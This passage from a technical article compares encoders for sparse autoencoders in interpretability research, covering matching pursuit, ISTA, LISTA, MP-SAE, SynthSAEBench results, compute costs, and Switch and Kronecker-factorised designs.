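It finds the atom that best matches the residual, uses the score as that latent's value, and subtracts the atom's contribution. In the example, it first picks $e_1$ with a value of 1.2, which leaves $(0,\,0.8,\,0,\,0)$. The new scores are 0, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.4. Atom 5's score dropped from 1.0 to 0.4 because most of its first score came from $e_1$. It then picks $e_2$ with a value of 0.8, which leaves a residual of zero, so the code is exact.

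With this dictionary, matching pursuit finds the right support for any two atoms of unequal positive strength, but it can get the magnitudes wrong. Suppose the activation is $e_1+0.8\,d_5=(1.4,\,0.4,\,0.4,\,0.4)$. The algorithm first assigns $e_1$ a coefficient of 1.4 instead of 1, because part of $d_5$ lies along $e_1$, and then assigns $d_5$ 0.6 instead of 0.8. It never revises the first coefficient, so a squared error of 0.12 remains.

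Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by refitting all the chosen magnitudes after every pick, and here it recovers 1 and 0.8 exactly. The refit is a least-squares problem, which is hard to solve quickly on a GPU. Gradient pursuit approximates it with one gradient step on the magnitudes of the chosen atoms, using scores the algorithm has already computed. With two picks, it gives the same answer as matching pursuit, because the residual is perpendicular to the first atom when the second is added, so the gradient step does not change the first magnitude. It begins to correct earlier magnitudes at the third pick.

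Neither variant protects against a bad first choice. For the input $e_1+e_2+e_3=(1,1,1,0)$ and a limit of three picks, the scores are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1.5, so the first pick is $d_5$, which is absent from the input. If latents cannot be negative, matching pursuit ends with a squared error of 0.625. Orthogonal matching pursuit only reduces this to 0.5, because $d_5$ takes up one of the three picks. ISTA does better because it revises every latent at every step. With $\lambda=0.1$ it settles at $(0.9,\,0.9,\,0.9,\,0,\,0.1)$, with the false latent still active but very weak.

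The greedy failure depends on the three features being equally strong. If their strengths are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 instead, the first scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.875, and matching pursuit recovers all three features exactly. Vompa (2026) similarly found, in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, that the best algorithm depends on how quickly the latent values fall from strongest to weakest. They fall steeply in language models, which favours greedy subtraction, and more gradually in vision models, where the strategies perform more similarly.

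### Replacing the encoder after training

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes inference-time optimisation, which replaces a sparse autoencoder's encoder after training. Lewis Smith kept the trained decoders and used gradient pursuit to compute new codes. The main aim was to compare dictionaries using the same algorithm and the same number of active latents for each.

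On a one-layer language model, gradient pursuit generally gave a higher loss recovered than the original encoders at the same L0. Part of that lead may arise because one-pass encoders tend to give many latents tiny values, which add to L0 but hardly affect the reconstruction. Gradient pursuit rarely gives a chosen latent such a small value.

The dictionaries also differed in quality. The best one came from an autoencoder with an L0 of 99, and it remained the best even when gradient pursuit used far fewer than 99 latents. Smith then used the original encoders but kept only their most active latents, which supported a similar conclusion. An autoencoder trained to be very sparse may therefore learn a worse dictionary than one trained to be less sparse, even when the goal is very sparse codes.

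There is much less evidence on interpretability. Smith inspected a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference between the encoder's codes and those from gradient pursuit. For one latent plotted in detail, the two methods agreed closely when the feature was strongly present, but their weak activations were barely correlated. Google DeepMind left open whether those weak activations are noise or real signals that the two methods detect differently. For now, a claim that a latent is weakly active depends heavily on the method used to compute the code.

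### Learning the iterations

A solver that runs to convergence is slow, and Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed a shortcut in 2010. The ISTA update can be rearranged as

$$z_{t+1}=S_{\eta\lambda}\big((I-2\eta D^\top D)\,z_t+2\eta D^\top x\big).$$

Gregor and LeCun replaced the two fixed matrices with learned ones, which gives

$$z_{t+1}=S_\theta(Qz_t+Wx),$$

and ran this for a small, fixed number of steps. They trained the result like an ordinary neural network, with each step as a layer, to reproduce the codes of a full solver. The method is called LISTA, for learned ISTA, and turning the steps of an algorithm into layers is called unrolling.

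The matrix $Q$ corrects for overlap between atoms, which a one-pass encoder does not do, and learning $Q$ lets the network make this correction in fewer steps. With a single step $Q$ has no effect, so *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* describes a ReLU sparse autoencoder as one-layer LISTA, trained on the sparse coding objective instead of on codes computed by a solver.

A full $Q$ has one entry for every pair of latents, which is nearly 17 million for a dictionary of 4,096. David Chanin tested a version without it in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026). The encoder computes scores $h$ and a first code $z$ as usual, then corrects the scores using the reconstruction error,

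$$h\leftarrow h+\eta\,W(x-Dz),$$

and selects the latents again. One such correction is enough to repair the support in the two-atom example. The first code keeps latents 1 and 5, with an error vector of $(-0.5,\,0.3,\,-0.5,\,-0.5)$. With $\eta=0.3$, the scores change from 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 to 1.05, 0.89 and 0.82 for latents 1, 2 and 5, so the budget of two now goes to latents 1 and 2. The squared error falls from 0.84 to about 0.03.

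Claude Opus 4.6, working largely on its own, found the 2010 LISTA paper, which Chanin had not heard of, while trying to improve scores on a synthetic benchmark. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which is built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Claude combined five changes, which together raised the F1 score for detecting the true features from 0.88 to 0.97. The LISTA step contributed a few percentage points. Using one correction worked best. With more than three, or with a learned $\eta$, the autoencoder explained more variance but matched the true features less well.

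These gains have not clearly carried over to language models. Chanin reports that $\eta=0.3$ seems to break training there, and that the effect of smaller values is hard to distinguish from noise. A commenter on the same post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a method that changes only inference. The method tests whether removing each active latent would hurt the reconstruction, and switches off the roughly one-third that contribute little. The commenter had not tried it on a language model.

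Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more controlled test of LISTA with a full $Q$ and five steps. They trained the encoder and dictionary together and kept the 40 latents with the largest absolute values at each step. The closest one-pass design they compared it with is otherwise identical, including a penalty that discourages overlap between atoms active together.

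On synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the extra steps cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. In a harder version with clustered atoms, the error fell from 0.319 to 0.040. The inputs have length one, so these errors are fractions of the squared length. The improvement on activations from the language model Pythia-160M was much smaller.

| Autoencoder on Pythia-160M | Squared error | Language model's loss | Probing accuracy | Removing a false cue | Targeted removal |
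|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.166 | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Same design, one pass | 0.179 | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| Same design, five steps | 0.148 | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

Lower is better in the first two numeric columns, and higher is better in the rest. Probing accuracy measures how well a few latents identify labelled concepts. The last two columns show the results of switching latents off, either to stop a classifier relying on a misleading cue or to impair one classifier without affecting others.

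The five-step encoder reconstructs best and disturbs the language model least. However, its latents are no better at identifying concepts, and it is the worst of the three at removing a false cue. Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour TopK, where a value of zero clearly means a concept is absent. That would not explain the fall from 0.348 to 0.293 between the other two autoencoders, since both allow negative values. The extra steps also made separate training runs agree less with one another.

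The synthetic activations contained no noise and each had an exact sparse code, so nearly all the remaining error came from the encoder. On Pythia, the same change removed only about a sixth of the error. Either five learned steps still produce codes far from the best ones, or most of the remaining error comes from the dictionary and from activations that no set of 40 atoms can reconstruct exactly.

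Vompa's own design, IHT-SAE, also uses the residual to correct a learned first estimate, and it keeps a fixed number of latents after each round. The number of rounds in IHT-SAE and LISTA does not depend on how many latents are active, whereas matching pursuit needs at least one round per active latent.

### The matching pursuit autoencoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) puts matching pursuit inside the autoencoder during training. Its MP-SAE has no separate encoder matrix and uses the atoms themselves to score the residual. Training adjusts the atoms by backpropagating through the sequence of picks. If the algorithm picks an atom twice, that latent's value is the sum of the two contributions.

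Two properties of matching pursuit carry over directly. Immediately after each pick, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, since

$$d_{j_t}^\top r_t=d_{j_t}^\top r_{t-1}-a_t\|d_{j_t}\|_2^2=a_t-a_t=0$$

for atoms of length one. It follows that every pick lowers the squared error by exactly $a_t^2$. In the first example the error goes from 2.08 to 0.64 to 0. A user can therefore stop early or add more latents after training, and the error never rises.

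Costa and colleagues chose this encoder with hierarchies in mind. They call a dictionary *conditionally orthogonal* if atoms at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while atoms at the same level may overlap:

$$d_i^\top d_j=0\quad\text{whenever}\quad \mathrm{level}(i)\neq\mathrm{level}(j).$$

For instance, the atoms for "dog" and "cat" might overlap with each other but not with the atom for "animal". Once matching pursuit has subtracted the "animal" atom, the residual contains only what is specific to the kind of animal. This favours a conditionally orthogonal dictionary but does not guarantee one, because the residual is orthogonal to the atom just subtracted, but the next atom need not be. In the example with $e_1+0.8\,d_5$, the algorithm picked $d_5$ right after $e_1$, although the two overlap.

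Costa and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial hierarchy with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features are parents, and three of these have three children each. Every activation contains one parent and sometimes one of its children, for an average of 1.36 active features. They compared MP-SAE with a ReLU autoencoder, BatchTopK, and a Matryoshka autoencoder, which must reconstruct the activation several times using increasingly large portions of its dictionary so that the first latents learn general features.

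When all the true atoms were perpendicular, the ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed feature absorption, with the children's atoms tilted towards their parents'. The Matryoshka autoencoder avoided this in some runs, but made siblings' atoms point partly away from each other. MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and codes exactly, both in this case and when atoms at the same level had a correlation of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered part of the structure, and at 0.9 it kept the levels separate but no longer reproduced the overlap between siblings.

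This is good evidence that training with matching pursuit can produce a better dictionary. It is weaker evidence about one-pass encoders, because with 20 perpendicular atoms in 20 dimensions, multiplying the activation by the transposed dictionary gives the exact code in one pass. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem does not apply in this case. The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders could represent the right answer but did not learn it.

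The likely cause is the pressure to be sparse, since a child's atom that also contains its parent can replace two latents with one. The other autoencoders had to meet a target of 1.36 active latents, whereas MP-SAE had no target and continued until the residual was small or no new atom was being added to the code. The experiment therefore changed both the sparsity rule and the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) cites this work in arguing that one-pass errors are largest when features are correlated or hierarchical, but the encoder's limits cannot explain the result, at least in the perpendicular case.

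Most of the tests on real activations used vision models. Costa and colleagues trained autoencoders on the final layers of SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT, and MP-SAE explained more variance than the alternatives at every sparsity level. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but the ones it used together on one input overlapped less. On CLIP, which places images and captions in one space, standard autoencoders mostly learned latents that responded to only images or only captions, while many of MP-SAE's latents responded to both. A companion paper from the same group, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found a coarse-to-fine order on images of handwritten digits, where the first atoms picked resembled whole digits and later ones added pen strokes.

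The only language model in *From Flat to Hierarchical* is a four-layer network with about a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Costa and colleagues trained each autoencoder to use 100 latents and then varied the number. MP-SAE's error continued to fall beyond 100, while TopK's rose sharply. MP-SAE showed this flexibility only after enough training. The pattern of overlapping atoms was the same as in the vision models, but Costa and colleagues did not test whether the latents matched recognisable concepts.

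### Matching pursuit on larger language models

In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) compared MP-SAE with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values of about 85 and 265. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens.

MP-SAE explained more variance at both levels, and no latents died even though training included nothing to prevent this. But it did clearly worse at identifying labelled concepts across more than 140 datasets, whether the classifier used one latent or sixteen. It also had far more feature absorption than the other autoencoders, the opposite of the result on the artificial tree.

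Chanin argues that the better reconstruction and the greater absorption go together, because absorption is itself a way to reconstruct more with a fixed number of latents, and a more flexible encoder has more ways to use it. This explanation would also fit the result on the artificial tree, where MP-SAE had no fixed number of latents to meet. On Gemma, one version of MP-SAE always made exactly 85 picks, while the others stopped at a set residual or a maximum number of picks. All of them did worse than the standard autoencoders at identifying concepts.

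Chanin describes the study as not rigorous, and it covers only a few autoencoders on one layer of one model, but later work is consistent with it. With known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MP-SAE improves its reconstruction partly by fitting the interference between atoms. In October 2026, *Shaped SAEs* summarised matching pursuit on language models as improving reconstruction but not probing or absorption. That summary cites Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, so it is not independent confirmation. The design in *Shaped SAEs* applies a learned transformation to the activation and then scores every atom once, as in the first step of matching pursuit.

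Iterative codes can also reduce the data needed to build a dictionary. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reports using a million training tokens, instead of hundreds of millions, to match the performance of ordinary sparse autoencoders. This made it practical to build dictionaries for models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. When inserted into Pythia models, ITDA's reconstructions raised the loss about as much as a sparse autoencoder's did, or slightly more. In Gemma-2, they raised it substantially more.

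A more basic objection to strong encoders is that they may find features that play no part in the language model's computation, if the model cannot itself run the iterative algorithm needed to read them. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder in 2023 for this reason. Vompa replies that transformers can provably carry out LISTA-like iterations, so a model could store features more densely than one pass can read. The proof shows that a transformer with suitable weights can run these iterations, but not whether trained language models do.

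## The case for a one-pass encoder

Bricken and colleagues tried several iterative methods before settling on a one-pass encoder, and they report that standard dictionary learning had significant problems with overfitting. They say they chose the simpler design because it scaled to the 8 billion activations in their training set, and because they worried that an iterative method might be "too strong", recovering features that the language model cannot access.

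### Features the language model cannot read

Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, but this doesn't distinguish iterative encoders from transformers. A neural network certainly doesn't solve that problem in a forward pass, and practical sparse coding methods don't solve it either. ISTA solves a convex version of the problem and matching pursuit chooses features greedily, and each step of either method needs only matrix multiplications and a simple selection. The number of steps might distinguish them, since 100 ISTA steps are more than most language models have layers.

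Bricken and colleagues also point out that a sparse autoencoder closely resembles an MLP layer. Like a latent, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset and applies a nonlinearity, so the two should be about equally good at reading features out of superposition. This argument fits the model they studied, a one-layer transformer, because it has no later layer that could process the MLP activations they decomposed.

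O'Neill and colleagues argue that limiting the encoder to one pass is too restrictive, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. This is only partly convincing, because those rounds produce the activation, while the concern is about the later layers that read it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so only a few remain after layer 9, where O'Neill and colleagues trained their dictionaries. Deeper models can have more layers left at that point.

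A better reply is that the decoder is still linear, so however powerful the encoder is, each latent can only add a multiple of one fixed atom. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$, and a strong encoder computes a latent that is active when exactly one of them is present. Its atom would have to reconstruct $a$ on some tokens and $b$ on others. The best atom points halfway between them and leaves half the squared length unexplained. Two separate latents would reconstruct both cases exactly, also with one latent active at a time, so the training objective does not favor the combined latent.

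A linear decoder still allows some artificial features. A single latent for "A and B together", with an atom along $a+b$, can replace two active latents. This helps meet a sparsity budget whether or not the language model treats the combination as a unit. A one-pass encoder can compute this latent with $a+b$ as its row and an offset of −1, so the encoder's simplicity does not prevent such features.

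Whether the model uses a feature is an empirical question. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder without information about how its atoms affect the model's output, so they could use those effects afterwards as an independent check. Both simple and strong encoders need this check.

### SynthSAEBench

The overfitting that Bricken and colleagues mention is easier to study when the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench for this purpose. Its generator produces each artificial activation in four steps:

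1. It draws one random number per feature from a correlated normal distribution, and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature active on 40 per cent of samples and the rarest on 0.05 per cent.
2. It gives each active feature a random strength, averaging between 4 and 5.
3. It enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the 16,384 features, arranged in 128 trees in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only with its parent, its strength rises with the parent's, and siblings exclude one another.
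4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active. Their directions are random, but a short optimisation spreads them apart. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

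Five kinds of autoencoder were trained on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. Every dictionary had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because dictionaries for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark's MCC measures how closely atoms match the true feature directions, and its F1 score measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to its atom.

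Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1, the two measures of feature quality, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both measures. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came in between and were nearly equal. This order largely persisted when the researchers changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. When feature strengths were highly variable, however, the standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty had the best MCC.

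Even the Matryoshka autoencoder's F1 peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Each probe, like a latent in a one-pass encoder, consists of a row of weights, an offset and a threshold, so a single pass can detect features almost perfectly on this data. Most of the autoencoder's shortfall must therefore come from what unsupervised training learns. However, F1 measures only whether a feature is correctly identified as active, not errors in its magnitude.

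The design that Claude developed on this benchmark matched the probes' F1 and raised the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports an MCC ceiling of about 0.87, reached by a decoder with 4,096 atoms trained on the true codes. Even a perfect encoder would therefore leave the dictionary imperfect at this width.

### Fitting the overlap between features

To see why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the same 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap grew, explained variance fell for every architecture except matching pursuit, where it rose while MCC and F1 fell.

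At each step, matching pursuit selects the atom that best matches the residual, which can improve the reconstruction even when the feature the atom represents is absent. In a rough calculation, suppose the residual is a random vector left over from features that have no atom of their own. The best match among 4,096 randomly placed atoms then accounts for about 5 per cent of the residual's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1 per cent in 1,536. A one-pass encoder scores atoms only against the original activation, so it has less opportunity to select atoms in this way.

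This is good evidence that a stronger encoder can lower the error for the wrong reason. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar mismatch on other synthetic data, where three of four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7–9 per cent of the true features.

SynthSAEBench favours simple encoders in one respect, because its features are nearly perpendicular by construction. Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders depend on this property, and that matching pursuit is useful when it is missing. The benchmark's hierarchy determines which features occur together but leaves their directions unrelated, so "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to any other feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not model more complex geometry. They present the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails when features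 are linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model.

Nor does the result count against every extra step, since a single LISTA correction helped on the same benchmark.

### The cost per token

Cost is a more straightforward argument. Take an activation with 4,096 entries, a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 64 active latents per token, and count each multiplication and each addition as one operation. The encoder has to score every latent, which takes

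$$2\times 4{,}096\times 131{,}072\approx 1.07\text{ billion operations}.$$

The decoder can read just the 64 active atoms, which takes $2\times 4{,}096\times 64\approx 0.52$ million operations, about 2,000 times fewer than multiplying by the full dictionary. A dense ISTA step multiplies by the full dictionary twice, once to compute the reconstruction and once to compare the error with each atom.

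| Computation for one token | Operations |
|---|---|
| Decoding, active atoms only | 0.0005 billion |
| One-pass encoder | 1.07 billion |
| MLP encoder, 65,536 hidden units | 17.7 billion |
| Matching pursuit, 64 picks | 69 billion |
| ISTA, 100 dense steps | 215 billion |

A language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token. One-pass encoding adds about 7 per cent to that, whereas 100 ISTA steps require 13 times as many operations as running the model.

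The MLP in the table has half as many hidden units as latents, like the one that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2. Nearly all its compute goes into connecting the hidden layer to the latents. With 4,096 hidden units, it would need 1.11 billion operations in total, only 3 per cent more than a single pass. Compute is therefore a much stronger argument against wide hidden layers and long iterations than against nonlinear encoders in general.

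### Why training costs more than analysis

Training also requires computing gradients. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. With dense arithmetic, that is 6.4 billion operations per token in the example.

Most of this work is avoidable, because latents with a value of zero contribute nothing to the reconstruction and receive no gradient. Specialised GPU code can skip them everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, a matrix multiplication that must score every latent to find the active ones. Mudide and colleagues explain that this multiplication then becomes the bottleneck for training speed, and storing the scores becomes the bottleneck for memory. In the example, a batch of 8,192 tokens produces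 more than a billion scores.

Iterative encoders run their extra steps on every training token. Backpropagating through 100 dense ISTA steps would roughly triple the compute they need, and would require storing or recomputing the intermediate codes. Matching pursuit is also slow on GPUs because it must make its picks in sequence. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin reports that training on 300 million tokens takes about 24 hours, compared with about 2 for an ordinary autoencoder. Without limits on the number of picks, training could take more than 100 hours.

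Analysing text with a finished dictionary takes much less compute than training one. Running 100 ISTA steps on 10,000 tokens takes about 0.2 per cent of the operations needed to train a one-pass encoder on a billion tokens. Matching pursuit can also be sped up when the dictionary is fixed. If all the inner products between atoms are stored in a table in advance, each pick only requires subtracting one column of the table from the scores, and 64 picks add less than 2 per cent to the operations in one pass. The table would take up 34 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. During training, it would be out of date after every update because the atoms change.

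### Routing between smaller autoencoders

When scoring every latent is the bottleneck, an encoder can score fewer of them. Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAE divides the dictionary among several small TopK autoencoders, called experts. A router, a small matrix multiplication followed by a softmax, gives each expert a probability, and only the most probable expert processes the activation. The SAE multiplies that expert's output by its probability so that training can adjust the router, and an extra loss term encourages equal use of the experts. With eight experts, the encoder in the example would need 0.13 billion operations instead of 1.07 billion.

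Mudide and colleagues trained these autoencoders on GPT-2 Small with about 820 million tokens. For the same number of operations per token, a Switch SAE can have more latents, and it reconstructed activations better than TopK, gated and ReLU autoencoders. It often matched TopK's error with about a tenth of the training compute. With the number of latents held equal, it did slightly worse than TopK. The loss depends heavily on where in the model the activations come from, as these results for eight experts and 64 active latents show:

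| Activations | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |

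Duplication probably explains much of the loss. All the active latents must come from one expert, but features occur together in too many combinations for each feature to belong to only one expert, so several experts have to learn the same common features. Between 5 and 10 per cent of atoms had a near copy, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with almost none in a TopK autoencoder. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) also attributes the loss to poor specialisation and proposes activating two or more experts at a time, which reduces the savings.

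### Building latents from pairs of scores

KronSAE keeps all the latents available but computes them from fewer scores. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the encoder into $h$ heads. Each head computes $p$ base scores $u_i$ and $q$ extension scores $v_j$, and every pair gives one latent:

$$z_{ij}=\sqrt{u_i v_j}\ \text{ if both scores are positive, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

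TopK then selects among the latents of all the heads. The encoder computes $h(p+q)$ scores for $hpq$ latents. With $p=q=4$, eight scores produce 16 latents in each head, so the matrix multiplication takes half as much compute as it would with one score per latent.

In one head of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, a base score responded to the suffix "-like", geographical directions and spiritual ideas. Combining it with an extension score for spiritual concepts produced a latent for abstract spiritual language. Combining it with a different extension score produced a latent for geographical directions.

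Kurochkin and colleagues report that cutting the encoder's operations by more than 40 per cent reduced explained variance by less than 1 per cent. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with equal numbers of training tokens. Feature absorption also tended to be lower than with TopK, and automated interpretability scores improved as $p$ increased. Sun and colleagues attribute absorption to amortised encoding, but in these tests an amortised encoder with fewer operations tended to reduce it. But the gains depend on the selection rule. With JumpReLU at an L0 of 32, the factorised encoder lowered explained variance from 0.813 to 0.790.

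Sharing scores also restricts which latents can be active together. Suppose the correct code contains $z_{11}$ and $z_{22}$ from the same head. Then $z_{12}$ and $z_{21}$ are positive too, and

$$z_{12}\,z_{21}=z_{11}\,z_{22},$$

so the larger of the two false latents is at least as strong as the weaker of the two correct ones. Except in a tie, TopK cannot keep both correct latents without also keeping a false one. The design therefore works best if training places features that rarely occur in such pairs in the same head. Setting $p=1$ removes the restriction, but also the saving, since the encoder then computes $h(1+q)$ scores for only $hq$ latents.

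## The case that the dictionary limits quality

A better encoder cannot help much if the atoms point in the wrong directions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Vitória Barin-Pacela, Shruti Joshi and colleagues argue that this is the main problem with sparse autoencoders. On artificial data, a per-sample solver recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true dictionary but did poorly with most dictionaries learned by autoencoders. This is good evidence that the learned dictionaries were bad, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the autoencoders were trained on little data and the encoder may have made the dictionary worse during training.

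### Linear representation and linear readability

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two properties that researchers often treat as one. A concept is linearly represented if its presence adds a fixed direction to the activation. It is linearly readable if multiplying the activation by one fixed row of weights gives the concept's strength.

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show the difference. Take atoms $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ of length one, each at 120 degrees to the others, so that $d_1+d_2+d_3=0$. Every activation contains two concepts with strengths between 0 and 1, and a classifier has to decide whether the strength $z_1$ is above ½. Its training data pairs concept 1 with 2, and concept 2 with 3. A row $w$ with $w\cdot d_1=1$ and $w\cdot d_2=0$ is then always right, because it gives $z_1$ on the first pair and a negative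 number on the second. On the new pair, 1 with 3, it gives

$$w\cdot(z_1d_1+z_3d_3)=z_1-z_3.$$

With $z_1=0.9$ and $z_3=0.6$ the score is 0.3, so the classifier wrongly outputs no. If the strengths are uniformly random, the classifier's accuracy drops from 100 to 62.5 per cent. Training on all three pairs would not fix this, because the correct boundary runs parallel to $d_2$ for one pair and parallel to $d_3$ for another. Sparse coding with non-negative codes can still distinguish the pairs, because the atoms divide the plane into three sectors and each activation lies in the sector between its own two atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out the same geometry for a range of angles, using a longer first atom.

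In higher dimensions the question is how many dimensions each kind of reading needs. For $m$ concepts with $k$ active at once, sparse coding needs a number of dimensions that grows like the first expression below, and a linear readout with a small permitted error needs at least something like the second:

$$k\ln\frac{m}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}.$$

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, sparse coding would need activations with about 920 entries, and a linear readout would need about 20,000. Many language models have activations of about 4,096 entries, which would be enough for sparse coding but far too few for a linear readout.

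Both figures set an unknown constant factor to 1. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, sparse recovery took about twice the first expression, or 1,840 dimensions here, which still fits. There is no matching measurement for the second expression, and a constant of 0.2 would reduce it to 4,000. The number of active concepts matters even more. With 10 active instead of 100, the two counts fall to 115 and 500, and a linear readout fits easily. The second bound also applies to a purely linear readout, whereas a one-pass encoder adds a ReLU or TopK. A language model could therefore represent concepts that can't be read out, but the counts alone aren't enough to show that it does.

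### Combinations missing from the training data

The main experiments scale up the three-concept example. Each artificial activation mixes $k$ active concepts, usually 10, through a random matrix with fewer rows than columns. The number of concepts ranges from 50 to 10,000. During training, concept 1 appears only alongside concepts from the first half of the list. At test time it appears only alongside concepts from the second half, so the training data includes every concept but not these combinations.

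Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder with two methods that use FISTA, the accelerated version of ISTA. The first, which they call the oracle, is given the true dictionary and only computes the codes. The second is classical dictionary learning, which alternates between computing codes with FISTA and updating the atoms. They scored each method's codes by MCC and trained a classifier on them to predict whether concept 1 had a strength above ½.

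The oracle's accuracy on new combinations stayed at about 97 per cent regardless of the number of concepts, so the activations did contain enough information. The paper reports the oracle's lowest MCC as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. The first figure seems to be for familiar combinations and the second for new ones. If so, the oracle did somewhat worse on new combinations than the first figure suggests.

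With up to 500 concepts, classical dictionary learning reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, against 83 per cent for a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations. With 10,000 concepts, its MCC fell to about 0.3 and it no longer beat the probe. The paper is inconsistent about where this advantage ends, giving 500 concepts in the results section and 1,000 in the conclusion. Where dictionary learning failed, it did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, whereas the autoencoders usually did worse on new ones. The autoencoders' codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

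A more powerful encoder still failed on new combinations of concepts. In the three-concept setting, adding a hidden layer of 256 units made an autoencoder's codes almost perfect on pairs it had seen in training, but it still assigned activations from the held-out pair to those familiar pairs. This counts against larger amortised encoders, including the MLP that O'Neill and colleagues favour, at least when the training data leaves out whole combinations.

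### How much data the dictionaries had

Barin-Pacela and colleagues fixed the number of concepts at 100 and varied the number of training samples from 100 to 100,000. Classical dictionary learning improved from an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. Even with more data, ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and a JumpReLU autoencoder got worse, falling below 0.1.

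A shortage of data could explain much of the decline in classical dictionary learning at larger sizes, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of learning large dictionaries. The tests of different sizes all used 5,000 training samples, with 10 concepts active in each. Each concept therefore appeared in about 500 samples when there were 100 concepts, but in only about 10 when there were 5,000 and 5 when there were 10,000. In the test with 100 concepts, 10 appearances per concept gave an MCC of 0.5, while 100 gave 0.98. The method's limit of 500 to 1,000 concepts corresponds to 50 to 100 appearances per concept.

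SynthSAEBench suggests the same. Its autoencoders were trained on far more data than those in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, and their atoms reached an MCC of 0.78 even though there were more true features to find. That paper's text reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 between learned and true atoms with 5,000 concepts and 5,000 samples, for both autoencoders and classical dictionary learning.

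### Replacing the encoder and keeping the decoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' central test froze each trained autoencoder's decoder and computed new codes with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the encoder's output. MCC was between about 0.15 and 0.4 whether the codes came from the autoencoder's own encoder or from either version of FISTA. Classical dictionary learning, using the atoms it had learned, reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked. The autoencoders' atoms had about the right length, and giving them the exact true lengths did not change the results, so the error was in their directions.

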